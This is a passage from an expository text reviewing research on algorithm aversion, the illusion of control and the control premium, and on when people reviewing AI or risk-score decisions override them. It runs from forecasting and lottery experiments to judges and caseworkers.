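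Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), whose paper is also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared control over a model's predictions (outcome control) with control over how the model is built (process control). They only partly reproduced the benefit of outcome control and reported difficulty replicating such studies on online platforms for recruiting participants. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. People who had both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people who had one.

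Other ways of reducing aversion give people no control. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on many kinds of intervention and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had a larger effect, 0.55. The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. The rise from 32 to 76 percent in the first laboratory experiment was probably unusually large. By a standard conversion, it is an effect of about 1.05, roughly twice the effects in the online test-score experiment and the bicycle study.

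### How a small allowance can improve decisions

A small allowance can be worth having even if people adjust badly, because those who refuse the model do so much worse. The second-round errors from Study 3 give a rough idea of the gain. If 47 percent of people use a fixed model and the rest forecast alone, the average error is

0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5 percentiles.

If an allowance raises acceptance to 70 percent and the adjustments neither help nor hurt, it is

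0.70 × 18.2 + 0.30 × 24.5 ≈ 20.1 percentiles.

Adjustments would have to add about two percentiles of error to each forecast to cancel this gain. Forecasts that people could adjust without limit were worse than the model's by about that much. People allowed to adjust by up to two percentiles moved forecasts by only 1.3 on average, so they could not have cancelled the gain even if every adjustment had been in the wrong direction. This calculation combines results from two experiments and from people who chose their own methods, but the cap ensures that no one can add more than two percentiles of error to a forecast.

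The argument for letting people adjust the model assumes that they are free to refuse it. An organisation that can impose the model doesn't need their acceptance, and in the first round of Study 3, people who had to follow the model unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust it freely. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees who have to follow a model unchanged may become dissatisfied and press for a change, so an employer might still accept some loss of accuracy to keep the model in use.

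Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people in Switzerland the same test-score task but did not let them refuse help. Participants chose between estimates from the model and equally accurate estimates from another person. When they had to accept the estimates unchanged, they picked the model 66 percent of the time. When they could adjust them without limit, they picked it 7 percentage points more often, but their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0. No one could choose to forecast unaided, so accepting the model more often could not prevent the large errors that unaided forecasts can produce.

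### Why satisfaction is poor evidence of control

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in the results. They rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among those who could not. Their results were worse, but they received no feedback and could not know this. They also failed to correct the worst estimates. They changed 60 percent of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64 percent of those with smaller errors. Their changes to the worst estimates were smaller too, averaging 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3. Even in the right direction, a change of 9.6 percentiles leaves an estimate that was off by 26 still off by more than 16.

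This was a hard test for the reviewers, who had no information about the students beyond what the model had. But it shows that people can want control, use it often and feel better for having it without making decisions any safer. Cutting the allowed adjustment from ten percentiles to two removed most of people's power to correct a bad forecast but hardly changed how many accepted the model, so acceptance does not measure that power. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they are comfortable with their right to override will learn little about what share of the model's errors they catch.

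Suppose a clerk attaches the wrong records to a student's name. The model puts the student at the 30th percentile, but a teacher who knows the student would say the 80th. If the teacher can change the forecast by at most two percentiles, she can raise it only to the 32nd, and if she can change it by ten, only to the 40th. The limit that protects forecasts from uninformed changes is most restrictive when the reviewer has the best reason to intervene. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information the model lacks. In the working paper, they cite research by Fildes and colleagues on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments reduced errors and their small ones were unnecessary. A limit on the size of adjustments would have blocked the useful ones and allowed the unnecessary ones. A limit on the number of adjustments would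 suit such a company better, even though it did not improve accuracy in the airline task.

Removing the cap is not enough, because the model's answer also influences the person checking it. People in Study 1 who could change forecasts freely stayed much closer to the model than people who had not seen its answers. This kept them from making very large errors, but it can also keep a reviewer close to a forecast that is badly wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of defendants in simulated criminal cases.

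A company that wants customers to accept its model has a reason to let them adjust the forecasts only as much as it takes to persuade them, which may be far too little to stop a serious error. Letting participants change a model's inputs did not make them keener to use it, so not every kind of control satisfies people. The smallest limit Dietvorst and colleagues tested was two percentiles, and they suggest that a limit of one might have persuaded fewer people. Their experiments do not show whether people would value a control that had no effect on the outcome.

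## Lottery players and the illusion of control

Every ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance of winning, so choosing one's own doesn't improve the odds, yet many people value the choice. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer argued that they do so because they overestimate how much their own choice or involvement improves their chance of success. If she was right, people who review an AI system's decisions might trust their overrides simply because they made them.

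### Langer's tickets

In the best known of her six studies, Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to 53 office workers, with the whole $53 going to the winner. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven buyers picked their own card, and the other 26 were each given a card matching one that somebody else had picked. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name a price. Those who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, as Clark and Wohl (2021) recount in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*.

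With 53 tickets and a $53 prize, a ticket was worth $1 on average. Someone who asked for $8.67 based only on the odds would have to believe they had about a 16 percent chance of winning, when the chance was just under 2 percent. But even the people who had not picked their card asked for nearly twice what it was worth, which suggests that the prices reflected more than the odds.

Another of the studies varied how involved people were with their ticket, rather than whether they chose it. The more involved group learned their ticket's three numbers over successive days, while the other group learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with plainly better odds. In the more involved group, 64 percent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 percent in the other group. The more involved group was also more confident of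 winning. This result is closer to the problem of people overruling a better machine, because those who kept their tickets turned down better odds.

Langer concluded that people become too confident when a game of chance has features normally found in games of skill. The four features she named were choice, involvement, familiarity and competition. Choosing carefully and putting in effort usually help in a game of skill, and in her view people act as if they also help in a lottery.

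### What a high price can mean

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, raise one objection to reading the ticket prices this way that concerns motive: people can want to keep a ticket without thinking it more likely to win. A worker who picked a favourite player may like the card. People may also expect to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had picked it themselves, or may value having made the choice, whatever the odds. This objection is weaker against the study of involvement, where people also reported greater confidence, though fear of regret could still explain some of the refusals to swap.

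The other objection applies even when researchers ask directly about the chance of winning. Suppose people have to choose one of three boxes, knowing that a computer has put a prize in one of them at random. Seventy percent of them believe that each box has a one-in-three chance. The remaining 30 percent have a hunch about the middle box and give it a 50 percent chance, with 25 percent for each of the others. If they can choose, they all take the middle box, so the average estimate that choosers give for their own box is

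0.70 × 33.3 + 0.30 × 50 ≈ 38.3 percent.

If the computer hands out the boxes at random, people with the hunch get the middle box only a third of the time. Their average estimate for their own box is then (50 + 25 + 25)/3, or 33.3 percent, the same as everyone else's. Choosing doesn't change anyone's mind, but choosers look five points more optimistic because some of them can act on a mistaken belief they already held.

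Langer's result was also hard to reproduce. In 1995 Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber reported four experiments that failed to find her difference between people who chose their tickets and people who did not. They suggested that the few published successes might be exceptions among many unpublished failures. Nichols, Stich and Leslie, who had found the effect themselves, replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995) that there could just as well be unpublished successes. They also pointed out that the participants in the failed experiments were presumably Austrian, while theirs and Langer's were American.

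Nichols and colleagues cited a separate experiment by Camille Wortman, also from 1975, in which a red and a blue marble in a coffee can stood for a better and a worse prize. People who drew a marble themselves without looking felt more able to influence which one they got than people whose marble the experimenter drew. Liking a ticket cannot explain this difference, but reaching into the can is both an action and a choice, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

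Economists, who usually pay participants according to what they decide, have found little sign of the illusion. *Click'n'Roll* (2016) compared a risky task in which people could take control of how the uncertainty was resolved with a version in which they could not, and found no evidence of the illusion. *Are decisions under risk malleable?* reports an experiment designed to rule out several other explanations of the earlier results. People who were more involved in the lottery procedure valued their lotteries less on average.

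### Seventeen experiments on choice

Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust when they began their 17 preregistered experiments, which had 10,825 participants, most of them online. In the first seven, people who chose their own numbers or colours felt no more likely to win, and bet no more, than people who received theirs at random. This was also true when the odds were unknown or hard to work out. In two further experiments, people who chose between identical-looking chocolates did not expect to enjoy theirs more than people who were given one.

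One explanation for such results is that the questions were too crude to detect a real difference. To check this, the researchers gave participants 50 cents to bet on a number from 1 to 6. In one version, every number had a 35 percent chance of winning. In the other, the chances ran from 10 percent for the number 1 to 60 percent for the number 6, so choosing was a real advantage. People bet more when they could choose their number, but only in the second version.

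| What people reported or did | Chose for themselves | Received one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their chance of winning, from 1 to 9 | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| Bet on their number, all numbers equally good | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Bet on their number, some numbers better | 25 cents | 20 cents |
| Estimated chance that their box held the prize, two boxes | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| The same, three boxes | 35.6% | 32.1% |
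| The same, four boxes | 28.1% | 25.7% |

In the experiments in the last three rows, people gave a probability for their box, and choosers were slightly more optimistic. More than three-quarters of participants in each experiment still gave exactly the right probability. The difference came from a minority, as one would expect if some people had a hunch and chose accordingly.

The final two experiments tested this explanation. Some people estimated the chances of three boxes after choosing one, some after receiving one at random, and a third group before either had happened. Klusowski and colleagues then took the highest of each person's three estimates, whichever box it was for. If choosing creates an illusion, the highest estimate should be larger among people who have just chosen. If choosing only reveals hunches, it should be about the same in all three groups. (In the worked example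 above, it averages 38.3 percent whether or not people have chosen.)

Choosing a box did not raise the estimates in either experiment, even though a sizeable minority of participants thought the boxes were unequal after reading that they were equal. In the first experiment, the highest estimate averaged 39.9 percent before any selection, 38.4 percent after people chose a box and 39.7 percent after they received one at random. In the second, the averages were 38.0, 37.3 and 40.6 percent.

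In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. The share who rated the boxes' chances as unequal was 22.0 percent after choosing a box, 22.2 percent after receiving one at random and 20.7 percent before choosing or receiving one. They calculated that the results for the first two groups were 50 times as probable if choice has no effect as if it has one. People who believed in things like fate and horoscopes were much more likely to rate the chances as unequal, and so were gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling.

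These experiments tested only choice, with prizes of about a dollar and a single quick decision, so they don't show whether involvement or competition can create an illusion of control. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues have refuted an oversimplified version of Langer's theory. Real lottery players pick family birthdays or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so their choices also draw on beliefs they already have. On this view, choice is one of several things that can strengthen a sense that the game involves more than chance.

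Another of Langer's findings has held up better. She and Jane Roth found that people who win early in a series of coin tosses come to think they are good at predicting them. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023) repeated this experiment online with 289 people and found a weaker version of the same pattern. A reviewer whose first few overrides happen to turn out well could similarly come to think they are good at judging when to override.

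The evidence fits the view that a right to override an AI system lets people act on what they already believe about the cases. If choosing itself made people overconfident, the right would weaken the judgment of everyone who received it. As it is, an organisation worried about bad overrides should find out what its reviewers believe (for example, that the model is too strict with young applicants) and check those beliefs against the results.

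People do not always want a choice that makes no difference. In one of their chocolate experiments, Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people decide whether to pick a chocolate themselves or receive one at random. Only 31 percent wanted to pick. They had little reason to care, but if people always wanted control for its own sake, more of them would have chosen to pick, since they had nothing to lose by it.

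### When people do have control

Lottery players have no control over the draw, so if they misjudge their control, they can only overestimate it. In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) studied how people judge their control when they do have some. Participants' clicks worked 0, 15, 85 or 100 percent of the time, and participants then judged how much control they had, according to the description of the task in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016). People with little control overestimated it, but across three studies, people with a great deal of control underestimated it.

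One explanation for why people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot is that they judge it imperfectly. Someone with no control can err only by guessing too high, and the reverse is true for someone with complete control. Between the extremes, a person who is unsure may give an answer nearer the middle of the scale. On this account, people have no general tendency to overestimate their control, and lotteries give that impression because they test only people who have none.

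There is a problem with the evidence for this. Don Moore writes that Francesca Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had the raw data. His account is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers. In an April 2024 update, he reports that a preregistered repeat of the second study largely reproduced the original result. This makes the main finding more credible, but he reports no such support there for the other two studies.

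If the finding is right, reviewers with real power may underestimate their control, whereas lottery players overestimate theirs. Suppose managers reverse most of one loan officer's overrides, so that only 10 percent take effect, while 90 percent of a second officer's do. If each officer's guess falls halfway between the truth and 50 percent, the first will guess 30 percent and the second 70. The first officer will feel more useful than they are, and an employer who relies on that feeling may think the oversight is meaningful when it is only ceremonial. The second may let a wrong refusal stand because objecting seems less worthwhile than it is, which lowers the share of errors caught. Telling both officers that people exaggerate their control would make the first officer's estimate more accurate but the second's less accurate.

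People can underestimate their power and still overestimate their skill. The clicking task measured whether an action had an effect, but an override can take effect every time and still be wrong. In the admissions experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had complete control over their own forecasts and still overestimated their accuracy. An organisation therefore has to check separately whether overrides take effect and whether they are right.

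### Software controls that do nothing

Software designers can give people fake controls, like the "close door" button that does nothing in some lifts. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *The illusion of control*, studied such placebo controls in social media feeds. One slider supposedly set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be, but it shuffled them at random. Users were more satisfied with feeds that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often took responsibility themselves, even if the control was fake. People who blame their own use of a control are unlikely to discover that it doesn't work.

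The gain in satisfaction was about one point on a seven-point scale, but a later study by some of the same researchers found a much smaller gain. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale.

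Hsu and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of how the feeds displayed posts. The 2018 feed showed ten at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought up posts that people without a slider never saw. In the later study, anyone could scroll to more posts. Some of the satisfaction in the 2018 study may therefore have come from seeing extra posts, in which case the slider was not entirely a placebo.

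Only 28 percent of the people with a placebo slider used it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control and, through that, slightly more satisfied. Having a slider without using it did not raise satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues think that users' expectations explain the effect, but people chose whether to use the slider, which raises the same problem as Langer's tickets. People who expected the slider to help, or who already enjoyed the feed, may have been more likely to use it. The researchers adjusted for several such differences but could not rule out all of them.

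A control that does nothing can still help when the aim is to feel better. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who believed they could reduce the gas with a dial had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing. A reviewer's override is meant to correct wrong decisions, and a loan officer's feeling of control does not help an applicant whom the bank has wrongly refused.

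### From lottery tickets to skilled review

Lottery experiments can show that people value a useless choice or misjudge its effect, but they cannot show that a doctor or loan officer who insists on an override has the same illusion. The reviewer may know something the system does not. Clark and Wohl make a similar distinction within gambling. Poker players and sports bettors tend to overrate their skill, but their belief in it is not wholly illusory, because skill does affect their results. How far a reviewer's confidence is justified depends on their catch rate and false override rate, which a lottery player does not have.

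The reasoning about prior beliefs carries over more easily than the results do. Suppose a hospital finds that doctors are more confident in the diagnoses they changed than in those they left alone. Doctors change a diagnosis when they already have a firm opinion about it, just as people with a hunch about the middle box choose the middle box, so their confidence may have come before the change. To test whether making the change produced the confidence, the hospital would have to record the doctors' opinions before they could change anything.

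These experiments left out some of the conditions reviewers work under, including months of practice and responsibility for the result. Practice could correct a false sense of control or entrench it, depending on what the reviewer learns about past decisions. The participants who bet more only when choosing could improve their odds knew each number's chance of winning, but a reviewer has to work out the value of an override from what happened after earlier ones.

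## People who pay to keep a decision

Someone who turns down a more accurate forecaster may believe they can beat it, or may simply like to decide. To tell these motives apart, economists find out how much a person expects to earn from each option, then see which one they choose. People who decide for themselves even though they expect to earn less are paying a control premium. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because it can only lead people to expect too much from their own decisions.

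### A decision that needs no skill

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2014) reports an experiment that removed skill as a reason to keep control. The experiment paired participants, mostly students in Zurich, as a principal and an agent. The principal began with the right to run a project but could pass it to the agent. Whoever ran the project picked one of two versions, which usually favoured different players, and chose an effort level from 0 to 100. Effort cost money and set the project's percentage chance of success. An effort of 60 gave either player a 60 percent chance, so principals had no reason to think they were better at the job.

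The researchers asked each principal to set the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the project, without telling her what effort the agent had chosen. If the agent's effort reached her minimum, the agent ran the project, and otherwise she did. Her best answer was the effort at which she did not mind who ran it, whatever she expected the agent to do, because a higher or lower minimum could leave the project with the person she would rather not have run it.

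At that point she finds two lotteries equally attractive. In the control lottery she runs the project with the effort she has chosen, and in the delegation lottery the agent runs it with exactly her minimum effort. If she also values deciding, then

value of the control lottery + value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery.

To find the value of deciding, the researchers also had to measure how much each principal valued the lotteries with no decision attached. Later in the session, she priced the lotteries from all ten games she had played, in random order and with no mention of projects or agents. For each one, she named the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of playing it. She did not know that the lotteries came from her own earlier choices. The premium is the difference between her two prices.

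In one of the games, the principal gets 220 points from a successful project if she runs it, minus the cost of her effort, and 190 if the agent runs it. A failed project pays her 100. Suppose she would put in an effort of 60, which costs 36 points, if she ran the project herself, and would hand it over if the agent put in at least 50.

| Who runs the project | Chance of success | Her payoff if it succeeds | Her payoff if it fails | Her average payoff | Price she later names |
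|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 | 120 |
| The agent | 50% | 190 | 100 | 145 | 140 |

If she later prices the lotteries at 120 and 140 points, deciding is worth 20 points to her, or 16.7 percent of the lower price. A principal who cared only about her average payoff would have asked the agent for an effort of 40, at which the agent's lottery also averages 136 points.

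The example matches the average across the 69 principals, who priced the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent higher than the control lotteries. The premium was positive for 83 percent of the principals, and the average premium was positive in all ten games. The gap in average payoffs was smaller, at 7.1 percent. The gap in prices is probably larger because a principal who runs the project pays for her effort even if it fails, which makes the control lottery riskier.

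Bartling and colleagues also let principals pay to roll the dice that settled the outcomes, and 91 percent would pay nothing. They valued choosing the project and the effort, but not physical involvement that changed nothing, so an illusion of control does not explain the premium.

The premium roughly doubled when the researchers doubled all the payoffs. They take this as a sign that the premium matters outside the laboratory, where stakes are larger. But the increase was only 18.6 points, a little over one Swiss franc, which doesn't show whether people would give up the same percentage of a pension.

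The premium was also larger when the two players' interests were closer. The researchers suggest that people enjoy deciding less when one person's gain is another's loss. People in a conflict still have good reason to keep the decision, but the reason is the better outcome they can secure with it.

### Quiz answers and coloured shapes

Most decisions that people refuse to delegate involve skill, so researchers have to measure how skilled people believe they are. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering a different one correctly. Participants separately estimated their own and their partner's chances of success. Based on those estimates, they would have maximised their expected winnings by betting on themselves in 56.4 percent of choices, but they did so in 64.9 percent.

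The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. For example, someone who thinks their own answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and their partner's has a 66 percent chance gives up about 9 percent by betting on themselves.

Some participants were also overconfident. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared participants with imaginary bettors who had accurate beliefs and wanted only money. Participants chose to control their own payoff 20 percent more often than these bettors would have. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but only a control premium could explain 34 percent of it. The method depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately. A participant who understates their own chances out of modesty will seem to be paying for control when they are only betting on what they really believe.

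Owens and colleagues warn that researchers who infer people's beliefs from their choices may overestimate overconfidence. In the admissions experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who had seen both their own results and the model's bet on themselves, although on average they rated the model as more accurate. A control premium could help explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

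*The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), a draft of a paper published in 2017, reports a much higher premium. Participants repeatedly chose one of two coloured shapes, and a correct choice won £10 or avoided losing £10. The researchers led them to believe that hidden rules made some shapes better, but the results were random. Participants could then hand each choice to an adviser whose success rate and fee they could see.

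In the first experiment, which had 26 participants, people kept the choice in about 42 percent of the trials in which the adviser was the better option. In the second, which had 25, they did so in more than half. They rarely delegated when choosing for themselves was the better option. In the first experiment's trials with a possible gain, choosing personally was worth £5 on average, but people delegated at least half the time only once the adviser was worth about £7.53. They were not overconfident, since they rated their own accuracy at 49.88 percent, which was almost exactly right.

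The small samples are one reason to doubt the size of this premium. Another is that participants who had found no rule after 120 practice trials could reasonably suspect that there wasn't one. An adviser's 90 percent success rate would then look like luck, and paying for the advice would make little sense. Failing to delegate also cost an average of between 55 and 88 pence a trial, much less than the premium, because many advisers were either clearly worth using or clearly not.

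### People who would rather not choose

A newer method does not depend on beliefs about skill. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp had each participant choose ten times between two lotteries, and changed the prize in one of them until the person seemed to like both equally. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between those two lotteries instead of letting someone else choose. Neither lottery was better for that person, so choosing had no practical value.

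Of 1,422 participants, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose, and 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14 percent of the lottery's expected value on average, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9 percent. The average premium for choosing across all participants was only 5.0 percent because these opposite preferences partly cancel out.

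The method works only if people are indifferent between the two lotteries. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 49 percent of participants whose earlier choices had been highly consistent, and found a similar average premium of 5.6 percent. Established questionnaires about self-efficacy, the desire for control and similar traits did not predict who would pay, so an employer could not use them to identify staff who will hold on to decisions.

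### When the other decision-maker is a machine

Whether people would pay to keep a decision from a machine depends partly on why they want to make it themselves. Someone who dislikes being subject to another person's will might not mind a computer deciding, but someone who wants to rely on themselves would object whether a person or a computer decided. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira et al., 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan designed to separate the desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

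Freundt and colleagues found that the average premium fell by half when the decision would otherwise go to a coin toss instead of another person, though 46.7 percent of participants would still pay to choose. Part of the premium therefore seems to be for keeping other people out of one's affairs, and people may not pay that part to keep a decision from a machine. But a coin has no competence or aims, so it is an imperfect stand-in for an AI system.

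In two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) asked each participant how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If the experiments had offered only the AI, researchers would have seen the same reluctance and might have attributed it to algorithm aversion.

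Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to make one's own decisions. If so, better evidence of a system's accuracy will not persuade everyone to use it. But too little delegation is not enough to show a control premium, because a participant can accept that an agent does better than most people and still expect to beat it. To rule this out, a study needs participants' own estimates of how well they would do, as in the quiz experiment.

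When a decision is a moral one, people may prefer to give up control of it. Earlier research, much of it based on hypothetical cases, found that people want humans to make such decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real one. By default, a $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children, or delegate the choice. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect the participant's own pay.

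Participants delegated significantly more often to an AI than to another participant. The researchers had told them nothing about how the AI would decide or how good it was. People rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving, since a high opinion of the AI makes it easier to pass on an uncomfortable responsibility. Some people may sincerely have expected an AI to know more about charities than a stranger would, but that does not explain why the option to delegate raised their ratings.

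In both cases, people's resistance didn't match what they knew about the agent's ability. They kept decisions from an agent they knew to be better and gave one to an agent they knew nothing about, perhaps because of how pleasant or unpleasant it was to decide.

### What people keep and what it costs

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents wanted the AI to do an entire task in only 15 percent of answers, and none of it in 16 percent. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication and least willing to hand over emotional support. They wanted no automation in 32 percent of answers about mental-health tasks, compared with 10 percent for travel.

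One respondent would let the agent find suitable appointment times, as long as it would "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet when describing how they wanted the AI to work, people explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding its work in only 8.8 percent of answers, and asked for help or collaboration in 66 percent. The researchers had not asked about a veto, so people who did not mention one may still have expected one.

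Trust predicted these preferences much better than fear of losing something worthwhile did. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 points more desired automation, while each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life was associated with 0.08 points less. Survey respondents had no performance figures, so their trust included guesses about accuracy that the laboratory participants did not have to make. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's conclusion. Respondents also did not have to give anything up to stay involved, so the survey cannot show how much people would sacrifice for it.

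The bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much people lose by keeping control. Groups without AI reached about 54 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the Delegate, which acted in the player's place, added about 8 percentage points, while access to the Advisor, the most popular version, added less than one. The gain from the Delegate is no longer statistically significant after a correction for comparing three versions, so the loss from keeping control in this game might be close to zero.

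Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal sent it unchanged 71 percent of the time. When they edited it, they more often made the trade smaller. The Coach had less influence, as only 30.5 percent of players changed their offer after hearing its comments. Goodwill may have offset some of the lost gain, because modest, even-handed swaps can maintain it between people who will deal with each other again. Time pressure may also have affected players' choices, since each turn lasted 60 seconds and they spent about ten of those waiting for the model's answer.

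About 21 percent of players wanted no AI help in future games. Beforehand, they had been if anything less confident about the game than the players who wanted help, so overconfidence is not an obvious explanation. But the researchers had deliberately not told anyone that the model outperformed people, so these refusals don't show that players would knowingly accept worse results to keep control.

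*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, by Normann, Rulié and colleagues, reports a market experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Between 45 and 86 percent did so. As with adjustable forecasts, significantly more delegated when they could override the algorithm, so some people care more about having the final say than about doing the work themselves.

### Whether a control premium is a mistake

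People who knowingly pay to decide are spending money on something they want, as they would on a concert ticket, and are not wrong about any fact. Bartling and colleagues link this desire to an old argument in philosophy. John Stuart Mill thought that people who choose their own plan of life use abilities they would otherwise leave idle, and Robert Nozick argued that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. On this view, an outcome can be worth more to people because they chose it, and an economist who counts only the money leaves out part of the payoff.

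This defence requires people to know the price. Participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues knew it because they stated it themselves. Outside the laboratory the cost is harder to see, particularly when it builds up. Suppose someone manages their own savings and earns 4 percent a year when a fund would have earned 5. One percentage point may seem a fair price for making one's own decisions for a year. After 30 years, the saver has 25 percent less than the fund would have provided. Some people would still choose this, but they should see the 30-year figure as well as the annual one.

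If the saver has seen both figures and no one else depends on the money, there is a strong case for letting them decide. An adviser can point out the loss but has no better claim than the saver to say what making the decision is worth to them. The case is weaker when others share the loss. In the bargaining game, a player who insisted on making their own offers may also have reduced what the other two could gain. Zhu and colleagues found some sign of this but caution that the players who did well without AI while others delegated may have been better bargainers.

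When professionals keep a decision for themselves, other people usually suffer most of the harm from their mistakes. Suppose caseworkers who judge benefit claims alone are right 90 percent of the time, while an AI system is right 93 percent of the time. Over 10,000 claims, leaving the decision to the caseworkers means 300 more wrong answers. Claimants and the public bear the effects of those errors without having agreed to them, while the caseworkers have the satisfaction of deciding.

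The philosophical argument doesn't cover this case either. Freundt and colleagues define the preference they measure as a wish to decide one's own outcomes, and Mill was writing about a person's own life. A judge who insists on deciding whether to jail a defendant is making a decision about someone else's life. If autonomy matters here, it is a reason to give the defendant more say.

A better defence of professional control is that it may indirectly help the people affected by the decisions. Bartling and colleagues cite research in which entrepreneurs and scientists accepted lower earnings for work that gave them more independence. An agency that leaves decisions to its caseworkers might therefore attract better caseworkers. Claimants would benefit only if this prevented more errors than using the system would, and the agency could check whether it does.

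The people affected may also want a human to decide. A patient who prefers a doctor, knowing that a machine is more accurate, accepts the added risk of error for themselves, and a clinic can respect that preference by asking each patient. Bail is harder because a wrong release can harm a future victim, so the defendant cannot accept the whole risk alone. A defendant may also want a judge who can give reasons and answer for the decision. That is a claim about fair treatment, and it cannot be settled by comparing error rates or by whether the judge enjoys deciding.

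An organisation can use the method of the quiz experiment to find out whether its staff are keeping control even when they expect worse outcomes for other people. Before each decision, reviewers would estimate their own chance of being right and the system's. If a reviewer overrides the system because they think it has missed something, the organisation can check that belief against the results. If a reviewer rates the system as more likely to be right and overrides it anyway, they may be putting their own wish for control ahead of the people affected, unless they can point to a difference in the harm the two errors would do.

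The minority who would pay to avoid choosing present the opposite risk, because a right to override is a burden to them. If reviewers resemble the participants studied by Freundt and colleagues, about a quarter would prefer to leave the choice to someone else, and they can easily do so by approving the system's output. The participants' lottery choices affected only themselves. The donation experiments suggest that people may be even keener to hand over a decision when it affects others and every option is uncomfortable.

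## Judges, hiring managers and child-welfare screeners who overrule a score

Most people in the experiments so far had no more information about a case than the model did, but professionals often have more. A recruiter may have interviewed the applicant, and a child-welfare screener has read or heard what a caller says is happening at home. If professionals override scores because of this extra information, an organisation that forbids overrides could make worse decisions.

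### Outcomes that nobody sees

Field data rarely show whether people who overrule a score make better decisions than the score would have produced, because a decision often prevents anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of them miss a court date or commit a new offence, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. Following a risk score would also have meant releasing 80 people, but 10 of them are people the judge kept in jail. Of the 70 who would be released either way, 9 commit misconduct. If none of the other 10 would have done so, the score's rate is about 11 percent. If all of them would have, it is about 24 percent. The court's records therefore cannot show whether the judge did better or worse than the score.

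People may also overrule a score because they want something it doesn't measure. A judge may prefer to release fewer defendants, and a manager may accept a worker who will leave sooner but works faster. A researcher who counts only the outcome the score predicts will mistake such choices for errors.

### Managers who hired against a test

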